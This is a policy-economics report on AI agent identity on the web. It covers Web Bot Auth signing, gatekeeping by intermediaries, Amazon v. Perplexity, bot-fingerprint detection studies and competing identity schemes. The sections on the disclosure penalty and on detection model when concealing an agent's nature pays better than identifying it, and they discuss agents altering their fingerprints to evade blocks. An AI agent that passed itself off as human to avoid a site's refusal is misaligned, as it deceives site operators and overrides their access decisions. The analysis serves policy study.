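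Verified bots are automated visitors that Cloudflare has reviewed and recognises. Many, such as search crawlers, work for the company that runs them. In late August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category, "signed agents", for agents that act for individual users. For an agent to qualify, its browsing platform must sign its requests and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first group was ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the browser platforms Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

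Other networks added verification. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes signature checks on the company's servers, and the hosting company Vercel lets ChatGPT's signed requests through its bot protection.

AWS made signing easy for many deployers at once. On 30 October 2025, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) announced signing for AWS's agent browser. AgentCore creates the keys, signs the requests and registers the identity with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security, a bot detection company. The deployer only has to switch on a setting, so its cost of signing, *c* in the model, falls close to zero.

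On 1 September 2026, an IETF working group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major as its own document. Web Bot Auth is therefore no longer just one company's proposal, and engineers from competing companies can change it. The draft is not yet a standard. It expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, and working groups often change drafts substantially before publication.

These dates show which companies support the protocol, but not how many agents use it. The launch announcements from Cloudflare, Akamai, Vercel and AWS don't give the share of agent traffic that carries a signature, so we can't tell from them whether signing is close to a critical mass. Cloudflare says that more than half of the traffic to its sites is automated, but that figure includes every kind of bot, signed or not. Counts of "verified" agents would also be misleading, because AWS, which classifies over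 650 types of AI bot and agent, accepts a documented range of internet addresses as verification in place of a signature. The AI Agent Index found that only one of 30 products signed its requests at the end of 2025, but that product, ChatGPT, may account for far more than a thirtieth of agent traffic.

### Checking a signature and admitting the agent

A network can verify an agent's signature and still block the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* covers the signed browser that other companies still list as ChatGPT Agent. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify the browser's signatures automatically. Sites on Vercel need no further set-up to admit it, but OpenAI gives instructions for site owners who use the other three. An Akamai customer, for instance, has to create a new bot category, add ChatGPT Agent to it and set the category to "allow".

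A deployer gains from signing only on sites that treat its agent better for it. If a network verifies signatures for 25% of sites, more than 80% of those sites have to reward signing before deployers pass the 20% threshold. If only half of them do, the effective share is 12.5%. Signing then costs a deployer 2,000 euros and brings in 1,250 euros of benefit, even though the network verifies signatures for every site it serves.

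Most owners of small sites will probably never change these settings, so much depends on the default. The clearest example of adoption through a default is a change AWS made on 21 November 2025 to its web application firewall, which filters traffic to websites (AWS, 2025). The firewall's rule for AI bots had blocked unverified ones. After the change, it automatically allowed agents that Web Bot Auth had verified, so an agent could gain access by signing its requests even if the site's owner had never heard of the protocol. The change covered only sites that use CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network.

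A default can also shut agents out. From 15 September 2026, new Cloudflare domains block agents and AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements but still admit search crawlers, according to the company's changelog. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) explains that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page. A site's access policy can still block an agent that signs its requests. OpenAI tells Cloudflare customers who want to admit its signed browser to set it to "allow" in the AI access policy menu.

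The same network can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to sign through a default setting that few customers will check. A deployer that invests in signing now has no guarantee that the default will still favour signed requests next year.

### Who decides which agents are legitimate

If most sites keep the default, the intermediary decides in practice which agents are legitimate. The website Agent Community describes Cloudflare's recognition programme as "centralized and curated". An operator has to apply, meet a policy and send enough traffic, and can drop off the list if its traffic dwindles. Agent Community calls this quality control for paying customers but gatekeeping for the wider web.

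The traffic requirement is a particular problem for small operators. A new purchasing agent may need recognition before shops will let it in, and it can't build up traffic until they do. Someone who runs a single agent at home may never send enough requests to qualify.

The protocol doesn't need a central list, since a site can fetch keys from a domain it has never seen. But at launch, Cloudflare's version checked whether a request used a key Cloudflare already knew, and if not, fell back on its existing bot detection. An operator that hadn't registered therefore gained nothing on Cloudflare's network by signing its requests correctly.

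An agent that runs locally can still qualify as a signed agent. The first group of signed agents included Goose, an open-source tool designed to run on the user's own machine. But Goose had the backing of Block, a large payments company, so its acceptance is weak evidence that a hobbyist's agent would be accepted.

Small deployers can avoid applying by renting a large platform, which makes signing easy but gives up much of the attribution it was supposed to provide. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* explains that AgentCore would move to separate keys for each customer once the protocol was final. Until then, a shop can't use the signature to tell AgentCore customers apart. If the procurement service ran on AgentCore, the stationer's complaint would have to go through AWS, and a shop that blocked one careless customer's agents by their signature would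 also block the procurement service.

AWS and Cloudflare also have a conflict of interest. AWS sells a firewall that admits verified agents and a browser that makes agents verifiable. Cloudflare placed its own Browser Rendering product in the signed-agent category it created. Even if both companies treat everyone fairly, a rival browser company has to ask a competitor for recognition.

The intermediaries reply that their customers make the decisions. Akamai lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block verified agents. Gowrie told the IETF group in *Vercel Use Cases* that Vercel takes a neutral stance on which bots are good or bad. Customers who write their own rules do make the decisions, but Gowrie's presentation also lists a feature that automatically blocks unverified non-human traffic, so Vercel's decisions about whom to verify affect every site that uses the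 feature.

Cloudflare's reply is to open up the list. On 30 October 2025, it and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore proposed a common registry format for finding operators' keys, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Cloudflare says in its announcement, reproduced on the site enggist, that it wants open curation that does not lock in customers or small sites. It points to the public lists of bots' internet addresses that site owners already use. A trade association could then publish a list of purchasing agents that its member shops accept, which would give an agent that Cloudflare rejected another way to reach those shops. For this to help, networks would have to accept outside lists, and shops would have to choose one over the default.

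The intermediaries also have a good argument for some curation. Any spammer with a domain can produce valid signatures, so someone has to check how agents behave. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced continuing checks on whether verified bots follow a site's instructions, including robots.txt, which lists pages bots should avoid, and the standard response asking visitors to slow down. A small shop could hardly run such checks alone. Public criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would address much of the gatekeeping objection without ending the checks.

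### Let's Encrypt as a model

Website encryption once had a similar entry barrier. A site needed a certificate from an issuer that browsers trusted, which often meant a yearly fee and manual work. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer that opened to the public in 2015, made certificates free and automatic. An applicant's software proves control of a domain, for example by placing a particular file on the website, and receives a certificate within minutes. Let's Encrypt doesn't require a minimum amount of traffic, and no employee reviews the application.

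Chan and colleagues suggested the same approach for agent IDs. With request signing, an automated registrar could check an operator's key file and add its address to a public list. The registrar could use the test in Meunier and Major's draft, in which the server that publishes the keys signs its response with each of them to prove that it holds the private keys. Both the procurement service and a competitor with ten customers could join in an afternoon.

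But joining a list is useful only if sites, or the networks that serve them, accept the list. Browsers accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates from the beginning because IdenTrust, an established issuer, had vouched for it. An automated list of agents would need similar support from companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and AWS. These companies would have less control over individual agents' applications to join, but they could still refuse the whole list.

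Website certificates also serve a simpler purpose. They protect the connection even when a fraudster owns the site, and browsers do not treat them as proof of honesty. Shops want to use agents' signatures to decide whom to let in, and free automatic listing is as convenient for abusers as for anyone else. Suppose a domain costs 10 euros a year and a shop allows each newly listed agent 1,000 requests an hour. For 1,000 euros, an abuser can register 100 domains and send 100,000 requests an hour. If the shop starts new agents at 50 requests an hour and raises the limit for those that behave well, the same 100 domains initially allow only 5,000 requests an hour. An honest small operator could still place an order on its first day.

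This is harder for people who run their own agents. Everyone who uses ChatGPT's browser sends the same identifier, so a shop can't use it to recognise any one of them. If only one person uses an identifier, every site their agent visits can recognise them, which is why Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to an individual. An automated service could give home users new addresses every few weeks, but each new address would start again at 50 requests an hour.

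## Why an agent may gain by not identifying itself

Free signing software makes it cheaper for an agent to identify itself, but it doesn't change how a site treats an agent it recognises. The stationer might raise its rate limits for the procurement service's agent. It might also block the agent, slow it down or charge it a fee. People using Chrome rarely face any of this, so a deployer can gain if its agent passes for one of them. The disclosure penalty is what an agent loses because a site can recognise it.

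### The disclosure penalty in numbers

Suppose a completed task is worth *V* to the deployer. If the agent identifies itself, sites block it in a share *r* of tasks, but the deployer gains a side benefit *g*, such as fewer CAPTCHAs. On average, identifying yields

*V*(1 − *r*) + *g*.

If the agent conceals what it is, sites detect it in a share *d* of tasks. It then fails the task, and the deployer also pays a penalty *F*, such as damages. Concealing yields

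*V*(1 − *d*) − *dF*.

With *V* = 100, *r* = 0.4, *g* = 5 and *F* = 0, identifying yields 65. Concealing yields 90 if sites detect 10% of concealed agents and 60 if they detect 40%. Identifying is better when the detection rate *d* is above (*rV* − *g*)/(*V* + *F*), which is 35% in this example.

| Detection rate *d* | Blocking rate *r* | Penalty *F* | Identifying yields | Concealing yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
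| 10% | 40% | 0 | 65 | 90 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 65 | 60 |
| 10% | 40% | 300 | 65 | 60 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 95 | 90 |
| 40% | 100% | 0 | 5 | 60 |

At 10% detection, identifying the agent becomes the better choice if the penalty rises above 250 or the blocking rate falls below 15%. Fees work like partial blocks. If 20% of sites refuse the agent and the rest charge a quarter of the task's value, the deployer keeps 80% × 75% = 60% of the value, so *r* is again 0.4.

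The formula assumes that a detected agent always fails its task. A shop might instead treat an agent it has caught like one that identified itself, and block 40% of both. Concealing then yields *V*(1 − *dr*), which is 84 at 40% detection and 60 at 100%. Even with perfect detection, honest agents would be ahead by only the side benefit of 5. Sites that want agents to identify themselves therefore have to treat the ones they catch concealing their identity worse than the ones that disclose it.

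The disclosure penalty can also reverse the network effect. In the earlier model of signing and verifying, each additional site that verified signatures made signing more attractive. Suppose instead that half of the sites that read signatures use them to block agents. As the share of sites that read signatures rises from 25% to 80%, the share of all sites that use them to block agents rises from 12.5% to 40%. The spread of verification could then make deployers less willing to sign.

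### What agents do in practice

Wang and colleagues' test of Cloudflare's free bot detection gives a small example of how an agent can be penalised for identifying itself. When they switched on Cloudflare's controls against AI bots, the controls fully blocked only one agent, Meta's Manus. They think Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it identified itself, since it is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also stopped requests labelled ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, which came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the two companies' browsing agents, which ran on the researchers' own computers, finished their tasks. ChatGPT Agent also finished, although it signs its requests, so identification does not always lead to a block.

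In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that only one of 30 agents signed its requests. For 16 of the 30, they found no clear statement about how the agent accesses websites or handles CAPTCHAs and robots.txt. Browser Use advertises that it browses "like a human", which suggests that some customers will pay to avoid recognition.

These counts don't show how many companies hide their agents on purpose. Only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries, and 13 of the 30 are business platforms, which generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

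More recent evidence covers only a few products. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that do not use Web Bot Auth, the request-signing protocol. OpenAI, the first company to sign requests at scale, signs those from its cloud agent but not those from Atlas, its local browser. Not signing is not necessarily an attempt to hide, because tying a key to one person creates a privacy risk.

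### Why silence does not look suspicious

In many markets, staying silent would backfire. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers may reveal the quality of their goods even when no law requires it. Suppose the batteries in used phones hold anywhere from 0% to 100% of their original capacity, spread evenly, and every seller can show buyers a free and reliable test result. If nobody shows one, buyers expect 50%, so sellers with better batteries show their results. Buyers then expect only 25% from the sellers who stay silent, so everyone above 25% shows a result too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst battery has nothing to gain by showing a result.

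If the argument holds for agents, careful deployers will sign first. Shops will then suspect unsigned agents, and the next most careful deployers will sign to escape the suspicion. This might work if every unsigned visitor were an agent, but unsigned agents are mixed in with people, whom shops want to serve.

Unravelling starts with whoever has the best news to reveal. The stationer's best visitors are human customers, who have no credential to show and no reason to get one. Suppose 1,000 unsigned visitors include 900 people, who bring in 2 euros each, and 100 agents, which cost the shop 3 euros each on average. The shop earns 1,800 − 300 = 1,500 euros if it admits them all and nothing if it refuses them all. It would gain by refusing unsigned visitors only if more than 40% of them were agents.

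When careful deployers start signing, the unsigned group can become more attractive to the shop. Suppose the 60 least troublesome agents sign, and the other 40 cost the shop 5 euros each. The 940 remaining unsigned visitors now earn the shop 1,600 euros, or about 1.70 each, compared with 1.50 before. The unsigned agents are worse on average than before, but there are fewer of them among the same 900 people.

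The argument should work better where people rarely go, such as a software interface built for agents. It could also work on ordinary websites if people had an easy way to prove that they were human. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sites may come to rely more on hardware-backed signals, in which a device vouches for its user. Visitors without those signals would then look suspicious, including people with older devices. The signals also wouldn't show whether the person or the agent is in control when an agent runs on its user's own computer.

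### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent of this kind led to the first appeals court ruling on agents and United States anti-hacking law. The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional Assistant that can do tasks such as shopping. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (a line of text naming the visiting software) that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but neither kept Comet out, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

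Amazon had in effect announced that it would block every visit by an agent that identified itself. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, an agent would gain only the side benefit of 5 by identifying itself, and it would do better to conceal its identity unless Amazon detected more than 95% of concealed visits.

Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and the CFAA's California counterpart. The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and allows civil claims as well as prosecutions.

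On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, though she considered it a close question. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that she found Amazon likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. Perplexity appealed, and temporary stays kept the injunction from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

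The injunction would have given the Assistant little reason to identify itself. It was based on Amazon's refusal to give permission, and the Assistant would still have needed that permission after identifying itself.

On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for it to carry out in the browser. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon, so the court found that Perplexity's own computers had never entered Amazon's.

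Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant inside the store. The court disagreed, reading "whoever" in the statute to mean a person and calling the Assistant a tool, however advanced. On this reading, the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help. The court distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

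The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The court was also not convinced that Amazon needed urgent protection. According to Cooley, the court found the evidence of harm weak and abstract, such as the claim that the Assistant might not choose the best price. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

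### What the ruling leaves open

The judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or its maker's servers contact the site directly. An agent that browses from its developer's cloud, as ChatGPT Agent does, may therefore have less protection than Comet. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to admit agents, so Amazon can still try to block Comet if it can detect it.

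Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray mentions breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). Such claims can succeed. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from a website did not violate the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

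A one-off payment of that size would deter small operators more than large ones. Suppose each task is worth 1 dollar and a site detects 10% of concealed visits. With the other numbers unchanged, the penalty must then exceed 2.50 dollars per detected visit to make identifying worthwhile. Damages of 500,000 dollars exceed that level only if the site detects fewer than 200,000 visits, which corresponds to fewer than 2 million tasks. At 10 million tasks, the damages come to 50 cents per detected visit, and concealing is still more profitable. A permanent injunction is harder to absorb because it can end the operator's access altogether.

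On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. The complaint also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The appeal depended on what Perplexity's servers did, so the accusation could matter if Amazon proves it.

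Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, yet Muse users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. A large retailer can evidently recognise some agents without their cooperation, although nobody outside Amazon knows how many visits it misses.

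### Should a site be able to refuse an agent?

Amazon argues that applications offering to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared agents to food delivery apps working with restaurants and online travel agencies working with airlines. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, but Meta says that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

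The other party to a transaction clearly benefits when an agent identifies itself. If the stationer knows that an agent placed the order for 40 boxes, it can ask for confirmation before shipping. But Amazon is asking for the right to refuse agents as well as for agents to identify themselves, and attribution requires only that they identify themselves. An operator that expects its agent to be blocked as soon as it is identified has little reason to identify it.

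A shop may also refuse agents for reasons that have little to do with safety. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Shoppers might prefer an agent that ignores recommendations and compares prices elsewhere, but the shop could lose sales as a result.

Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches content for a user. In court, it argued that any intent to enter protected parts of an online store belonged to the user, since its assistant acted on the user's directions. An office manager who sends a colleague to buy pens doesn't need the stationer to approve that colleague. But the comparison is a stronger argument for access than for anonymity. Unlike a colleague's misread order, which affects one office, a fault in a widely used agent can cause the same mistake at thousands of shops, and those shops need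 to know that the mistakes are connected.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supported Perplexity in a brief with two branches of the American Civil Liberties Union. Its lawyer Jake Karr called the ruling a win for user control and for independent journalism and research. He said computer crime laws should not punish tools that automate people's access to their own information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also supported Perplexity in a brief with Mozilla and three other organisations.

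If a platform's refusal were enough to make access a crime, the platform could decide which tools its users and critics may use. That is a strong objection to using hacking law as Amazon proposed. But Karr didn't argue in the statement that agents should be anonymous. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which large platforms may refuse them. Some bills propose only a ban on concealment, which would raise *F* but leave *r* unchanged, so honest agents in the example would still lose 40% of their tasks.

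### How well can sites detect agents?

In 2026, three research groups tested whether a website can recognise an agent from its fingerprint, the pattern of technical and behavioural traces a visitor leaves. Each group set up test sites, recorded visits by agents and people, and trained software to tell them apart. The table gives F1 scores for the first two studies and accuracy for the third. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses agents or raises false alarms.

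| Study | Agents tested | Human comparison | Best result | Result with less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7, with 1,000 sessions each | 56 students | F1 of 1.00 | F1 of 0.93 to 0.97 on a type of task missing from the training data |
| Kang and colleagues | 6, with 30 sessions each | 30 people | 100% accuracy on full sessions | F1 just over 0.60 after three requests |
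| Fayolle and colleagues | 6, in a set of 1,383 visits that also covers people and older tools | The researchers' own computers | 99.3% accuracy | 59.6% accuracy from network address data alone |

In the example, if shops detected 99% of concealed agents, concealing would yield 1, compared with 65 for identifying. But the Cloudflare test suggests that many ordinary sites detect far fewer than the threshold of 35%, since the only agent Cloudflare fully blocked had probably identified itself. Paid products may detect more, since Wang and colleagues tested only the free tools.

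The software also got its high scores on agents it had already seen in training. Wang and colleagues' classifier cannot identify a new agent, and Kang and colleagues did not test theirs on new versions of the same products. Agents change quickly, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several of their tools during a four-month study.

Whether a site can wait for a reliable answer depends on what it is protecting. In Wang and colleagues' test, accuracy levelled off after about a minute when the software used all its information, and most tasks took up to three minutes. A shop could therefore often get an answer before checkout. A news site has less time, because an agent may need only one page.

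Agents that run on users' own computers are the hardest to identify. Fayolle and colleagues found that software using network data distinguished cloud agents well but confused local ones, which share their users' internet connections. It needed details of the browser itself to tell local agents apart. Comet's design, which helped Perplexity in court, may therefore also make the agent harder to detect, so local agents may have the strongest incentive to stay unidentified.

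False alarms also matter because a shop that blocks a customer loses a sale. Suppose a detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If 100 of 10,000 visitors are agents, it flags 99 agents and 99 people, so half of the visitors it stops are customers. The studies are too small to show that real error rates are even this low. If a detector wrongly flags none of 30 randomly chosen people, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Students on a test site are also unlikely to represent all online shoppers, such as those who use screen readers.

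### Can detection replace cooperation?

Detection could give operators a reason to have their agents identify themselves, but it may work less well once shops rely on it. Wang and colleagues found that the agents they tested did not actively evade detection in their default form. If many shops began to block agents by their fingerprints, operators would have more reason to change those fingerprints. Kang and colleagues think that imitating a person convincingly would be costly, but they left testing detection against operators who try it to later work. The measured detection rates may therefore be higher than shops would get in practice.

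Even perfect detection would not provide attribution, because it would give a shop the product's name but not the deployer's. Kang and colleagues note that their software could not even tell two products apart if they used identical back-end systems and made decisions the same way. The deployer's name has to come from the deployer or from a company that already holds the deployer's records.

Detection is more useful when a shop also welcomes agents that identify themselves. An agent can identify itself at some sites and not at others, so the stationer can make identification worthwhile without waiting for Amazon to change its policy. If the stationer blocks only 10% of identified agents, the detection rate needed to make identification the better choice falls from 35% to 5%. It could then act only on its most certain detections and turn away fewer real customers. A shop that refuses all agents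 needs to detect 95% of them to get the same result.

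## Competing protocols and competing issuers

A shop that wants agents to identify themselves has to decide which kinds of identification to accept. By late 2026, it could choose from half a dozen schemes, most of them unfinished. Some do different jobs and work well together, while others do the same job in incompatible ways. The companies that check the claims agents make under these schemes also compete for customers.

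### What each scheme tells a shop

The stationer might ask about the order for 40 boxes: which operator sent the request, which registered company is behind that operator, whether the office manager permitted the purchase, and which running copy of the agent placed the order.

Web Bot Auth, the request-signing protocol, identifies the operator by its web domain. To learn which company owns the domain, the stationer could use the verifiable LEI, a digitally signed version of the 20-character code that identifies companies in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the codes and offers the signed version, now presents verifiable company identity as essential for payments by agents, as McConvey reported in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (2026).

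The usual way to show a user's permission is OAuth, an IETF standard that lets software use an account without the user's password. The office manager would log in to the shop and approve a limited permission, such as placing orders, and the shop would give the agent a token to present with each request. OpenID Connect, built on OAuth, adds a standard way to tell a site who the user is. According to the OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), existing standards can secure simple agents that work inside one company or with one user's data, but work poorly for chains of agents that cross several organisations.

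Engineers are extending OAuth to deal with this. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two of the extensions. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions, which could include a spending limit. Transaction Tokens pass details of the permission down a chain of agents and services, so that the permission can become narrower at each step. Neither would have helped with the order for 40 boxes. The agent checked out as a guest, so the office manager had no account at the shop for a token to refer to.

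The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking for a way to give an agent its own login, tied to its user's identity. NIST says this work is still in its early phases.

Two newer proposals identify the running agent. In March 2026, the identity verification vendor Vouched donated a framework to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which renamed it KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System"). It uses decentralised identifiers, which an agent can prove it controls without a central login provider, and verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed statements. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) reports early demonstrations in which a shop could verify the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission.

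The other proposal is an individual draft by Fane (2026), *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*. It uses the same two technologies and adds a trust score and a public log of the credentials issued. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and publication there doesn't imply endorsement. Some details would need work before wide use. For example, each agent's identifier contains only eight hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations. Among 77,000 agents, there is an even chance that at least two share an identifier, so a registry would have to catch duplicates.

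| Scheme | What a shop learns | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which web domain the operator controls | IETF working group draft, in use |
| Verifiable LEI | Which registered company is involved | GLEIF is promoting it for agent payments |
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | What the user permitted, and who the user is | Long established; extensions for agents in progress |
| FIDO's agent work | Which user the agent is tied to | Early phases |
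| KYA-OS | Which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission | Specification and prototypes in development |
| OpenA2A AIP | Which agent is acting, what it may do and how it scores | Individual draft |

Most of these schemes can be used together. The procurement service could sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, use a verifiable LEI to link its domain to a company, and present an OAuth token as proof of the office manager's permission. KYA-OS has an entry level that works with identifiers from OpenID Connect, so a company can start with the login system it already has.

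KYA-OS and OpenA2A AIP compete more directly. Both give each agent an identifier and a portable credential that states what it may do, and a shop gains little from running both. Fane presents OpenA2A AIP as a complement to OpenID Connect and to protocols for communication between agents, but it also has rivals, including three other drafts he cites that use the abbreviation "AIP".

Schemes that are technically complementary may still compete for the same budget. If the stationer can afford only one integration this year, it will probably choose the one that solves its most expensive problem. If that problem is fraud, it would probably adopt proof of the user's permission before an identifier for the running agent.

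### The cost of fragmentation

If 1,000 shops each support three rival schemes, they need 3,000 integrations. At the earlier model's assumed 3,000 euros per integration per year, they would pay 9 million euros a year, compared with 3 million for one common scheme. The three schemes together would identify no more agents than the common one.

This raises the critical mass. In that model, a site gains 10,000 euros a year from verification if every agent signs, so it needs 30% of agents to sign to cover the 3,000-euro cost. With three equally popular schemes, a site that supports all of them pays 9,000 euros and needs 90% of agents to sign. A site that supports only one pays 3,000 euros but recognises only a third of the signed agents, so it also needs 90%. With four schemes the threshold would be 120%, so verification would never pay.

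Costs would probably rise more slowly in practice, because a shop can reuse some of its code. If the first scheme costs 3,000 euros a year and the others 1,000 each, the threshold for supporting all three is 50%. A large intermediary can reduce the cost per shop much further by building three integrations and offering them to all 1,000 shops. Fragmentation therefore gives small shops another reason to depend on an intermediary.

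Shops may also decide to wait. Suppose the stationer expects one scheme to win within a year, and integrating with a scheme costs a one-off 6,000 euros. If it picks a scheme now, it gains 1,000 euros of benefit in the first year, but with three equally likely winners it has a two-thirds chance of having to pay for a second integration. The expected cost of that second integration is 4,000 euros, which exceeds the 1,000 euros gained, so waiting is better. The stationer should choose now only if it is more than 83% sure of the winner.

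Every other shop can make the same calculation. If they all wait, the first-year benefit stays small and no scheme becomes more widely used than the others, so they face the same choice next year. A credible announcement by a few large marketplaces could persuade them to stop waiting.

The largest company may gain from keeping the schemes apart. Suppose one network serves 60% of sites and a smaller rival serves another 20%, and each issues its own agent IDs. If they recognise each other's IDs, either ID works on 80% of sites. If the large network refuses the rival's IDs, its own still work on 80%, but the rival's work on only 20%. Using the earlier figures, a deployer would then make a net gain of 6,000 euros a year from the large network's ID and nothing from the rival's. If the rival retaliates by refusing the large network's IDs, the large network's advantage falls only to 4,000 euros.

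Refusing to recognise a rival's ID also has a drawback for the large network, because the sites it serves can no longer recognise agents that carry only that ID. Site operators who care enough may change networks. But most of them would have to notice the problem first, and a deployer can avoid it by buying the large network's ID. Without a legal duty to recognise rivals' IDs, small issuers would depend on pressure from the large network's customers.

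Governments can divide the market too. China released seven national standards for connecting agents, including rules for how agents identify themselves, according to *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026). These standards could reduce fragmentation within China but increase it between China and other countries. A shop that sells both in China and abroad may have to support two systems, even if each market has settled on one.

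### Lock-in and the internet's routing protocol

Even if one scheme wins, it may not be the best one. Suppose everybody uses a scheme that brings each deployer 8,000 euros a year, and another would bring each 10,000 if everybody switched. A deployer that switches alone loses the 8,000 euros and gets nothing in return, because no shop reads the new IDs. Everyone therefore stays with the old scheme.

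The internet's routing protocol, BGP, shows how long this can last. Networks adopted its current version in the mid-1990s. Researchers described a secure version in 2000, and the IETF published another, BGPsec, in 2017, but hardly any networks use either.

The technical reason is that BGPsec verifies a whole route using a signature from each network along it, so one network that doesn't take part breaks the chain. A network that rejected unsigned routes would lose contact with most of the internet, but while it accepts them, an attacker can send one too. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) found that such a protocol, when only partly adopted, adds little protection beyond that of a simpler existing check.

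The simpler check has been adopted much more widely. The owner of a block of internet addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce them, and other networks can discard announcements that contradict it. Each network that discards them protects itself from some false routes without waiting for its neighbours to do the same. By May 2024, these records covered more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older and still dominant address system. The check can catch errors like the false YouTube routes of 2008.

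Agent identity has a similar division. A shop can verify an operator's signature without help from anyone else in the chain. To verify that an agent three steps removed from the office manager still has her permission, the shop needs an unbroken record from every company in between. If adoption follows the same pattern as in BGP, signatures that identify the operator will spread years before records of the whole chain, and schemes that are useful only with the full chain will struggle to gain adoption.

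Agents may already be locked into password sharing. In a NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their own login details, and that a business may then be unable to tell the agent from its user. Sharing passwords is bad for attribution, but it works on every site with a login page, and the site doesn't have to adopt anything. A new scheme has to compete with that convenience. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path".

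### Why communication protocols converged first

Protocols that let agents communicate have spread much faster. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a standard way to find and use outside tools and data. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of 30 agents supported MCP at the end of 2025, while only one signed its web requests. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents pass tasks to one another. Six of the 30 agents supported it, all business platforms.

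Rival companies also gave up some of their own projects. IBM launched the Agent Communication Protocol, a competitor to A2A, in early 2025. By the end of that summer, IBM had merged it into A2A under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation took in four more projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Vaughan-Nichols, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, 2026). These cover reusable skills, access to models, training environments and isolated places to run code, and none of them is an identity scheme.

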